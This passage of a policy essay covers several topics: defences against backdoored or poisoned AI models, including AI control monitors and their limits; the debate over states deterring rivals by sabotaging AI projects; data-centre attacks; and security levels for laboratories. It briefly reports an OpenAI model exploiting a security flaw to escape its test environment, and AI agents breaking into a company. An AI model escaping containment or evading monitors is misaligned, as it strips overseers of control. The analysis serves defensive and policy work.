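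The last defence, AI control, is meant to work even if developers never learn whether a model is sound. They monitor the model while it works and block harmful actions, whatever the cause. This is the only one of the four defences that could help against a backdoor that every earlier check missed. It works best when the harm is obvious, such as an attempt to copy files to an unknown address. It would do much less against a security flaw that looks like an honest mistake, or against advice slightly biased in one direction across thousands of conversations. Monitoring also protects only the copies that the developer runs. Someone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one may not monitor it.

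Banerjee and Aarne recommend using all four defences together. If each caught half of all attacks and failed independently of the others, only 1 attack in 16 would get past all four. But the failures may not be independent, because an engineer who knows what the filters look for, which tests the model will face and how the monitors work could design one attack to avoid them all. If every defence missed the same half of attacks, using all four would stop no more attacks than using one. A company can reduce that risk by assigning testing and monitoring to people who do not build the model. This takes time, because each group has to explain its work to the others, and small developers may not have enough staff.

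Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market will pay for these defences. Companies invest heavily in keeping their service running because they lose revenue as soon as it stops, but a backdoor costs them nothing until someone discovers it. Fear of a scandal that would hurt its reputation may encourage a company to prevent tampering, but it may equally encourage the company to avoid looking for it.

They therefore ask the US government to publish voluntary security standards, fund research on detecting subversion and set up a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share warnings. Sharing could help because a poisoned source in one company's data may also be in another's, though a company may hesitate to admit to its competitors that it was breached.

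Their most useful proposal is a government-led exercise in which intelligence staff test companies' infrastructure and private specialists try to poison leading models. If the specialists planted 20 backdoors and the developer found 6, everyone involved would know that the detection rate was 30% and could work to improve it. Today they can only guess at the rate. The organisers would need to plant the backdoors in copies that no customer will use, and destroy those copies afterwards. The measured rate would probably be higher than the normal one, since staff look harder when they know an exercise is under way.

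## The proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects

A government may be able to change a rival's plans for an AI project just by threatening to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats can keep any one state from dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), which discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

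MAIM is only loosely comparable to MAD, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would disrupt a project before it succeeded. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare such disruption with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

### Why a rival would not stay passive

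Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disarm a nuclear power. A promise to use it peacefully would not reassure a rival, because nobody could enforce the promise. The rival would also have reason to fear for its survival if the developer lost control of the AI, which would endanger even the developer's allies.

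According to "Superintelligence Strategy", the greatest danger is likely to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If recursion made research ten times faster, a state that started it six months before its rival could make five years' worth of progress before the rival started.

States can act on this fear because leading AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. They depend on huge data centres and a fragile supply of advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

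Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was building, and then try covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. After that come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that such a ladder helps by giving the developer a chance to back down and letting the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

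The paper also proposes ways to keep these threats from causing a war. Governments would explain in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would accept inspections, possibly aided by AI, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### A forecast or a policy?

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the default, because states can already disable each other's AI projects and would rather do so than accept domination. They also propose that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and agree on rules for it.

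In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the line between forecasting mutual sabotage and recommending it. A defender of the paper who replied beneath their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The difference matters because mutual sabotage could be a correct forecast and still be a worse policy than the alternatives.

Little public evidence supports the forecast so far. MIRI asks why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. One possible answer, from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, whatever politicians think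 of superintelligence. This is plausible, but a government that has prepared an attack may still be unwilling to order it.

### When sabotage is worth the risk

A rival deciding whether to attack weighs much the same factors as the single attacker in the earlier inequality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 30% chance that an AI project will cause it a loss of 100. Sabotage that works half the time then reduces its expected loss by 15. If sabotage also carries a 20% chance of an escalation in which the rival loses 60, the expected loss from escalation is 12. This is less than 15, so the rival attacks.

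If better security reduces the chance that sabotage succeeds to 25%, sabotage is worth 7.5 to the rival, which holds back. The rival would attack only if the chance of success were above 40%. A laboratory can therefore deter this attack without being impregnable, as long as the rival knows that the laboratory's defences have improved.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless argue against heavy hardening, because a rival might see it as the start of a bid for dominance. In the table, new defences double an alarmed rival's estimate of the danger. The last two rows replace covert sabotage with a missile, which works 80% of the time but has a 50% chance of causing the same escalation.

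| Attack considered | Chance of losing 100 | Chance attack works | Worth of attack | Cost of escalation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, weak defences | 30% | 50% | 15 | 12 | Attack |
| Covert, strong defences | 30% | 25% | 7.5 | 12 | Hold back |
| Covert, strong defences, alarmed rival | 60% | 25% | 15 | 12 | Attack |
| Missile, calm rival | 30% | 80% | 24 | 30 | Hold back |
| Missile, alarmed rival | 60% | 80% | 48 | 30 | Attack |

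The alarmed rival's net gain is 3 from covert sabotage and 18 from a missile attack. Defences against hackers could therefore provoke a more violent attack than the one they prevent. A rival that sees these defences being built may also strike before they are ready.

But an AI company has good reasons to improve its security even if it doesn't seek world domination. It may face thieves, spies and arsonists, and a network that a foreign intelligence service can enter easily may be easy for criminals to enter too. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardened its projects while also refusing inspections and negotiations would confirm its hostile intentions, but the refusals would be much better evidence of hostility than the hardening. A developer that let inspectors see what it was training while it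 improved its physical and network security could gain the protection in the table's second row with less risk of ending up in the third.

### Unclear red lines

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state must believe that its rival is both able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must base its decisions on such harms and gains. MIRI considers MAIM's main weakness to be its lack of clear red lines that outsiders can monitor.

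A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event that clear, so a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research. MIRI replies that AI speeds up research gradually, and that a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. A state could therefore cross the line unintentionally. MIRI also fears that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond.

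Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Laws influence behaviour even though they use undefined terms such as "reasonable". If talks failed to clear up a misunderstanding, an early and limited act of sabotage would show the developer that it had gone too far.

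The comparison with the power grid is of limited help, because a government that blacks out a foreign city knows it has done something hostile, while a company whose AI does 60% of its research this year and 70% next year may not think it has crossed any line. Courts can decide what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, but no court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over an AI project in time.

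Sabotage is also an unreliable warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of disruption can discourage a developer no matter who causes the disruption. That is true of the risk, but sabotage works as a warning only if the developer knows a rival was responsible. If hackers quietly spoil a training run and the engineers blame their own code, the developer learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

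MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and states that want those benefits may refuse to accept the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines with wider safety margins may prove necessary, so the two sides disagree partly about when to act.

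### Progress that rivals cannot see

A clear line is of little use if nobody can tell when a developer crosses it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide data centres underground or spread training across many ordinary ones. Even when development takes place in the open, a foreign government may misjudge how dangerous a model is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

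*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contrasts AI with planes and missiles, which states can count. Current measures of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments could assess the same project and disagree about who was ahead. Each might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but can obtain them only by threatening to punish a crossing it cannot yet detect. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets outside AI. MIRI calls this a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

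Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think that states are unlikely to build inspection systems unless forced to, and that deterrence could force them.

A government would fear hidden progress even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a mistaken estimate of that progress does more harm when governments have already agreed that suspicion can justify an attack. Iran's experience is also discouraging, because the bombing of its nuclear sites led to inspectors losing nearly all their access. A threat that nobody carries out might produce better results than the bombs did, but a state may have to carry out such a threat at least once before others believe it.

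### Dispersed and copied projects

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work. A developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another, and better methods may make it easier to train a model across several sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the best models still require billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centres that hold it are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on keeping up with rivals.

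How much dispersal helps depends on whether the sites can work separately. Suppose an attack on any one site has a 50% chance of success, independent of attacks on the others. If a developer spreads its work over four sites and can finish with any one of them, attacks on all four have about a 6% chance of stopping the project. If training needs all four sites at once, that chance is about 94%. A government that disperses its computers without changing how they train a model could therefore make sabotage easier.

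The technology may not stay centralised. The paper's defender, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepted this and suggested that a state could threaten to attack a rival's project merely for trying to build a large underground data centre. That would keep projects vulnerable to attack, as MAIM requires, but states would risk a conflict over a construction site years before it contained a dangerous AI.

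Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could probably steal a leading American model, which would prevent the United States from getting far enough ahead to dominate. The defender replied that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. It could even look more peaceful than a missile strike. But the thief may not adopt the owner's safeguards. Once the model has been copied, destroying the original data centre would also no longer remove the danger, although running the model on a large scale would still require many chips.

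### Would a delay be enough?

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers who notice tampering can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Physical damage may also be limited, as it was with Stuxnet.

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides continued at a slower pace, and he had not seen sabotage or even missile strikes stop development. Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The results of such games also depend on what the organisers assume about how well sabotage works.

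Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state has no reason to give up its AI programme to avoid sabotage, because it would then lose the programme just as it would if the sabotage succeeded.

One reason for a state to give up a project that rivals might sabotage is to save the money. Suppose a project costs 20 and has a 30% chance of producing a gain of 100. The expected gain is 30, so the state goes ahead. If sabotage would stop the project half the time, the expected gain falls to 15, and the state does better to save the 20. If sabotage would stop it only a quarter of the time, the expected gain is 22.5, and the state still goes ahead.

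But the threat deters a state only if the state places a modest value on superintelligence. If it values superintelligence at 1,000 instead of 100, the project is still worth 150 when sabotage stops it half the time, which is far more than it costs. A rival that puts its own possible loss at 1,000 would also be much more willing to attack. So if both governments believe control of the world is at stake, as MAIM's argument assumes, the threat of sabotage is least likely to deter the project and an actual attack is most likely.

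Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It would force that state to spend money on protection. It might also steer developers away from the riskiest methods, especially recursion, because those would be the most likely to provoke an attack. They want to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

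A delay of a few years could be valuable if governments used it. In Iraq and Iran, though, governments were much better at causing delays than at using them.

### What attacks on data centres have done

The length of a delay depends partly on how soon a damaged data centre can reopen. A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, suggests reopening could take a long time. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a redacted version that *TIME* saw. Gladstone AI's Edouard and Jeremie Harris spent a year on the research and visited a large company's data centre with former American special forces members.

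They concluded that today's leading AI data centres are vulnerable to model theft and cheap sabotage. They estimated that one kind of attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year at a tiny fraction of that cost. Repairs would be slow because many essential parts come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists. China could delay deliveries further if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. The United States can likewise restrict China's access to advanced chips, so each country already has some power over how quickly the other recovers.

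Data-centre operators and security officials told the researchers about two earlier attacks. In one, somebody stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. The other failed, but would have closed a similar site for months if it had succeeded. Perrigo does not say who was responsible, so the second case shows that somebody was willing to try sabotage, but not that a state was practising MAIM.

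The evidence is second-hand, and Gladstone AI works in the field whose dangers it describes. OpenAI said claims about weaknesses in its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen of CSIS, an independent expert, agreed that Chinese intelligence services far outmatch the American AI companies' defences. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade later, which is a reason to settle the argument about hardening before companies build them.

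Much better evidence of what physical attacks can do came from the Gulf in March 2026, when Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attacks that had begun on 28 February. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the AWS statement reported by Fortune (2026).

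The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that they were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency linked the attack in Bahrain to data centres' support for enemy military and intelligence activities. The American military used AWS, including to run an AI model for some intelligence work, but it was not known whether the strikes had affected that work.

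At the start of April, another reported strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they would target American companies (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). At the end of that month, Amazon still expected to restore its services within several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain was more than this backup system could withstand.

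Both sides of the argument over MAIM can cite this case. The attacks closed some sites for more than six months and permanently destroyed data, but most customers had already moved their work to other regions. Moving the training of a leading AI model would be much harder than moving a bank's payment software, because the developer would have to find a huge number of specialised chips elsewhere.

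The strikes also encouraged the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid. The UAE is reconsidering plans for a major AI data-centre project and may disperse the buildings, put some underground or make them blast-resistant, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

None of this tested MAIM. Iran was already at war, and it said it was objecting to military support, not superintelligence. Neither Bahrain nor the UAE has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strikes show that a state at war will hit a commercial data centre in a third country, but they are little evidence of whether China or the United States would hit the other's data centres in peacetime.

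### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

In the earlier example, such a threat might convince the rival that the chance of escalation was 40% instead of 20%. The rival's expected loss would then rise from 12 to 24, so sabotage worth 15 would no longer be worthwhile, even against a laboratory with weak defences. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that combines this threat with hardened data centres and secrecy about progress. They admit that it is risky, but think it may be no riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also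 leave open the chance of a decisive American victory, though that chance is what would frighten China into attacking early.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

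MIRI adds that if sabotaging AI projects causes only short delays, an attacker would need to threaten other targets as well to deter its rival. That would be deterrence by punishment, which MIRI considers more likely to escalate than deterrence by denial.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens to disrupt its project is defending itself. They expect opinion of MAIM to change as governments understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect an escalation ladder of limited responses to be safer than improvised attacks by frightened governments.

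There is a good case for an agreed escalation ladder if states are going to sabotage each other anyway. The claim that sabotage is self-defence is weaker, because it depends on what the project is for. A developer could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was building superintelligence to defend itself against a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that nobody could trust such an assurance. But the developer would have just as little reason to trust an attacker's promise to stop at the data centre. After a missile destroyed a data centre, the government that lost it would have very little time to decide what the next missile was aimed at.

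### Can the threat spare a rival's safety work?

A threat of sabotage encourages restraint only if developers who show restraint can expect to be left alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from acceptable uses of AI, such as ordinary consumer services. Safety research is harder to separate from dangerous work because researchers have to test the powerful model itself, often on the same computers that the company uses to improve it. An attack that cuts the electricity to those computers stops both the safety research and the dangerous work.

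Sabotage may set back safety work more than AI development. Suppose a company uses 80 units of computing power to develop its models and 20 to make them safer, and sabotage destroys half of this computing power. If its managers fear falling behind, they may keep 45 of the remaining 50 units for development. Development would then lose about 44% of its computing power, and safety work would lose 75%. Covert tampering could be worse, because a saboteur trying only to make a model less capable might also damage its safety training.

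The threat of sabotage could do more for safety than an attack would. If a state knew that its rivals would tolerate AI research directed by people but not AI research that AI systems carried out on their own, it might keep people in charge to avoid sabotage, which would itself be a safeguard. This would work only if the rivals could see that people were still in charge, and if they held back even when the project was pulling ahead.

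Leaving a project open to sabotage can also make its AI models harder to contain. Gladstone AI warns that powerful models may break out of poorly secured data centres. In a test Perrigo describes, an OpenAI model was supposed to retrieve some text but a fault prevented it, so the model used a security flaw to leave its test environment and get the text. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

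Many of the defences that stop a model from escaping would also stop foreign hackers from getting in. A state could secure its networks and leave its buildings exposed to missiles, but without the quieter forms of sabotage, its rival would have only the most dangerous ones left. A switch that let either government pause a large training run would do less damage than any form of sabotage, and safety researchers could keep working with the saved model. Each government would still have to trust the other not to use the switch merely to catch up.

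## Protecting laboratories and deterring attackers

A laboratory can make an attack harder without waiting for governments to agree on limits to sabotage, which may take years. How much protection it needs depends on the attackers it expects. A guard at the door may stop an arsonist, but not a staff engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 report on the theft of model weights, RAND introduced a scale of security levels for AI developers, from SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker that a company's defences should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to research ideas, and the last column of the table gives examples of the measures it describes.

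| Level | Attacker | Protection for research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Good industry practice |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Rules on who may see what, a programme to detect disloyal staff, separate networks |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel |
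| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still stricter separation of people, information and systems |

RAND does not tell companies which security level to aim for. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights than its ideas might reasonably choose SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the ideas.

Public judgements of AI companies' security levels in 2026 are vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who relied on experts and published literature rather than inspections, write only that most leading developers "might already be" taking the measures needed at the lower levels. Gladstone AI's researchers visited a data centre for their 2025 report, and Greg Allen agreed with them that Chinese intelligence services far outmatched the companies' defences. If they were right, no leading American developer had reached SL4 by then. The alleged bugging of OpenAI's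 conference room also suggests weak security, because SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, though one incident cannot establish a company's level.

### What the levels leave out

RAND built the scale around theft, so it covers tampering only in part. Limiting who can reach the weights also limits who can change them, but a company could keep its weights secret after training them on data that someone else had corrupted. An alarm for huge files leaving the company, for example, would not detect 250 poisoned documents being added to the training data.

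The scale covers violence even less. Neither the person who threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's gate nor the Iranian forces that sent drones against Amazon's data centres needed to breach a computer system.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that would run finished AI models. Engineers would divide the computer system into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. They would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as their designers intended. RAND thinks companies could build such a centre today with proven technology.

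The design protects a model's secrecy and integrity, so it should stop someone from stealing or altering the model after it is installed. It would not remove a backdoor acquired in training, or keep the model running after a missile strike, which can destroy the weights without revealing them.

These centres also operate under severe restrictions, with few outside connections, fixed software and little physical access. Fixed software is harder to tamper with, but also harder to repair when someone finds a flaw. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and trials, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

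### The price of secrecy

Research ideas are harder to secure than model weights, because a researcher can give away a better training method in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

A laboratory's ideas are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. If the rival were less careful than the owner, the theft would also leave the owner less time to work on safety before the rival caught up.

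Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, in which people see only the parts of the work they need. If 20 researchers share everything, any one of them could give away the whole project. Splitting them into four groups of five would limit what a spy in one group could give away to about a quarter of the project, but it would also reduce the number of pairs of colleagues who could discuss the work freely from 190 to 40.

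Losing those conversations slows research and can weaken safeguards. A safety researcher who doesn't know how colleagues trained a model may not know what to test for, and the person most likely to recognise tampering may be in another group. Outsiders lose even more, because academics cannot check a method that a company hides, and an employee who is forbidden to discuss work with outsiders may hesitate to report a danger.

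Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at SL4 and SL5 to conflict with productivity more when it protects ideas than when it protects weights. They doubt that a company can avoid this conflict by guarding only its few most valuable secrets, because ideas spread easily. SL3 is a more attainable goal for now, because companies can probably reach it without reorganising, and it addresses insiders as well as organised crime.

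### Making companies comply

A company that pays for better security bears the whole cost, while much of the harm from a stolen or corrupted model may fall on other people. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compare four approaches for AI:

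| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, required by law for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

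These ratings are the researchers' judgements, because nobody has tried the four approaches on AI companies side by side. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become and whether the market gives companies enough reason to protect it.

The case for requiring security by law is strong if the main worry is theft by a foreign state. If five companies have similar models and only four reach SL4, a thief can target the fifth, so a voluntary scheme that one company ignores protects very little. Protecting every company matters less for sabotage, because an attacker who wants to stop a particular company gains nothing by damaging another.

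A law could also restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes. The version that Mitch and colleagues describe includes inspections, tests by government hackers and protection for whistleblowers. The costs could drive out small developers or push some work abroad, where inspectors might have no access. Applying the strictest rules only to the riskiest models would reduce this danger, if the regulator can identify those models.

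### Guarding executives and everyone else

On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee through a door at Anthropic and showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it. According to records The Wall Street Journal saw, he said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026) leaves out that he wanted to warn someone, which makes the visit sound like a threat. The guard could not have known whether it was a threat or a warning. If the employee had made sure nobody followed them in, the man would have had to explain himself outside.

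PetaPixel reports that some technology executives now travel with armed guards and keep a low profile. Dakota Dominguez, an executive at a Silicon Valley security firm, said technology executives had no such protection a few years ago, but many companies now budget for it. The trend is plausible after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive and the attack on Altman's home, although Dominguez's firm sells guards and has an interest in describing a boom.

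People without bodyguards also receive threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In one case, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children.

Guarding executives may increase the danger to their staff. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into*, quotes a warning from Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that the risk may shift to researchers on open campuses. Past attacks give this prediction some support. The Mexican bombers addressed their parcels to university staff, and the vandals in Montreal chose a research institute rather than an executive's home.

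No company can provide bodyguards for thousands of people, but cheaper measures can help protect all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $5 million a year protecting ten executives. The same sum would provide $1,000 for each of 5,000 employees. That could pay for parcel screening, help removing home addresses from public websites, and a team that employees can call at any hour if they receive a threat.

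Employees also depend on guards, such as the one who dealt with the intruder in April, and guards may be poorly paid. The journalist Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that by September 2026 guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's campuses had authorised a strike, and that their union's president complained of pay of $22 an hour. A full-time guard earns about $46,000 a year at that rate, while Anthropic was offering $180,000 to $230,000 for an intelligence specialist. Anthropic responded to the strike authorisation by telling employees that it was best to work from home.

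### What punishment can add

Prosecutors rarely need a special law to punish an attack on a laboratory. The charges in the two OpenAI cases range from attempted murder to intercepting private conversations. American law also prohibits stealing trade secrets and damaging computers. Animal research has its own statute, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, but a similar one for AI would add little deterrence where the maximum penalty is already life in prison.

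A greater chance of capture probably deters more people than a longer sentence, but some kinds of attacker are much harder to identify than others. Cameras can film a lone attacker who comes in person, and police may arrest him within hours. A lone attacker who mails a bomb may stay free for years, as Theodore Kaczynski did, because he has no accomplice to inform on him.

When an insider attacks, investigators can start with a list of people who had access, but the innocent people on it had the same access as the attacker. The anthrax investigation took seven years, although only 14 people had access to the suspect flask's rooms around the time of the attacks. Detailed records of who entered a room or changed a file can shorten such an investigation and protect innocent colleagues.

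A state can work through hackers or recruited insiders and deny involvement. Many people suspect the United States and Israel of making Stuxnet, but no court has tried anyone for it. Even when investigators are sure who was responsible, they may be unable to arrest anyone, because a government is unlikely to hand over its own officers. The remaining penalties are sanctions and reprisals, which carry the risks of escalation that make deterrence between states dangerous.

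Penalties are least likely to deter someone who is ready to be caught. If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, he went straight from Altman's home to a guarded building and told the guards what he had come to do. Someone who behaves like that has probably not considered whether he faces 20 years in prison or 30. Prison can still keep such a person from attacking again. The threat of it may also deter a cautious accomplice who would otherwise have driven the car or rented the room, so penalties are more useful against groups than against people seeking martyrdom.

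### Lubrano's four recommendations

Lubrano recommends studying anti-technology violence properly, engaging peaceful critics instead of treating them as a security problem, and protecting critical infrastructure and individuals. He wants companies and public authorities to cooperate on protection rather than leave it to the police.

For infrastructure, he recommends removing single points of failure. If a district has a second power line, burning one set of cables no longer cuts off tens of thousands of homes. This lowers the gain from an attack (*G* in the earlier inequality) without anyone having to identify the attacker or read their messages. The second line also helps after storms and accidents, but it costs money and may stand idle for years.

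Better research would affect whom the police look for. Lubrano criticises a new American counter-terrorism strategy that makes far-left terrorism one of its top priorities. Anarchists have carried out many attacks on technology, but eco-fascists have attacked it too, and some of the violence against telephone masts has come from the far right. Some recent suspects have no clear ties to any movement. Officers who searched only left-wing groups would miss these attackers and watch many people who planned no violence.

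The most contentious recommendation is to engage critics. According to The National, Lubrano told an audience in Washington that people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it. At the same event, Veilleux-Lepage complained that technology executives often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. He defended a temporary halt to data-centre construction in New York State while officials studied the effects on water and the environment.

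Executives have reason to worry about rewarding violence, because if a government announces new limits on research days after a shooting, other people may conclude that shooting works. But refusing every limit that violent people also want would let one gunman defeat thousands of residents who sought limits peacefully. A government can reduce both problems by keeping to its planned timetable of hearings and votes and by publicly explaining the evidence for its decision.

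Engagement also has limits. People who want local control over a data centre may accept a fair decision that goes against them, but someone committed to ending industrial society will not. Engagement may still make it harder for such a person to find recruits.

### Watching for "anti-tech extremists"

American security agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a category of threat. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware, a New York bureau predicted in one report that disruption from AI could fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The WIRED article's author, Boguslaw, found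 that neither the department nor the FBI used the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in its public guides to domestic extremism, as the journalist Hedges noted when interviewing him.

Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes a Virginia bulletin warning that anti-government extremists influenced by conspiracy theories might watch technology sites to prepare for an attack.

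A bulletin from Philadelphia is the clearest example of how such warnings can mix threats with lawful opposition. Officials at the city's fusion centre apparently wrote it in December 2025, four months before the attack on Altman's home, and The Intercept (2026) published it in June. The officials expected violent extremists to step up their targeting of data centres, and had seen online posts about burning them down or visiting them with explosives. But they had only medium confidence in the threat to local sites and no specific information about any plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) adds that the newspaper could not verify the document independently.

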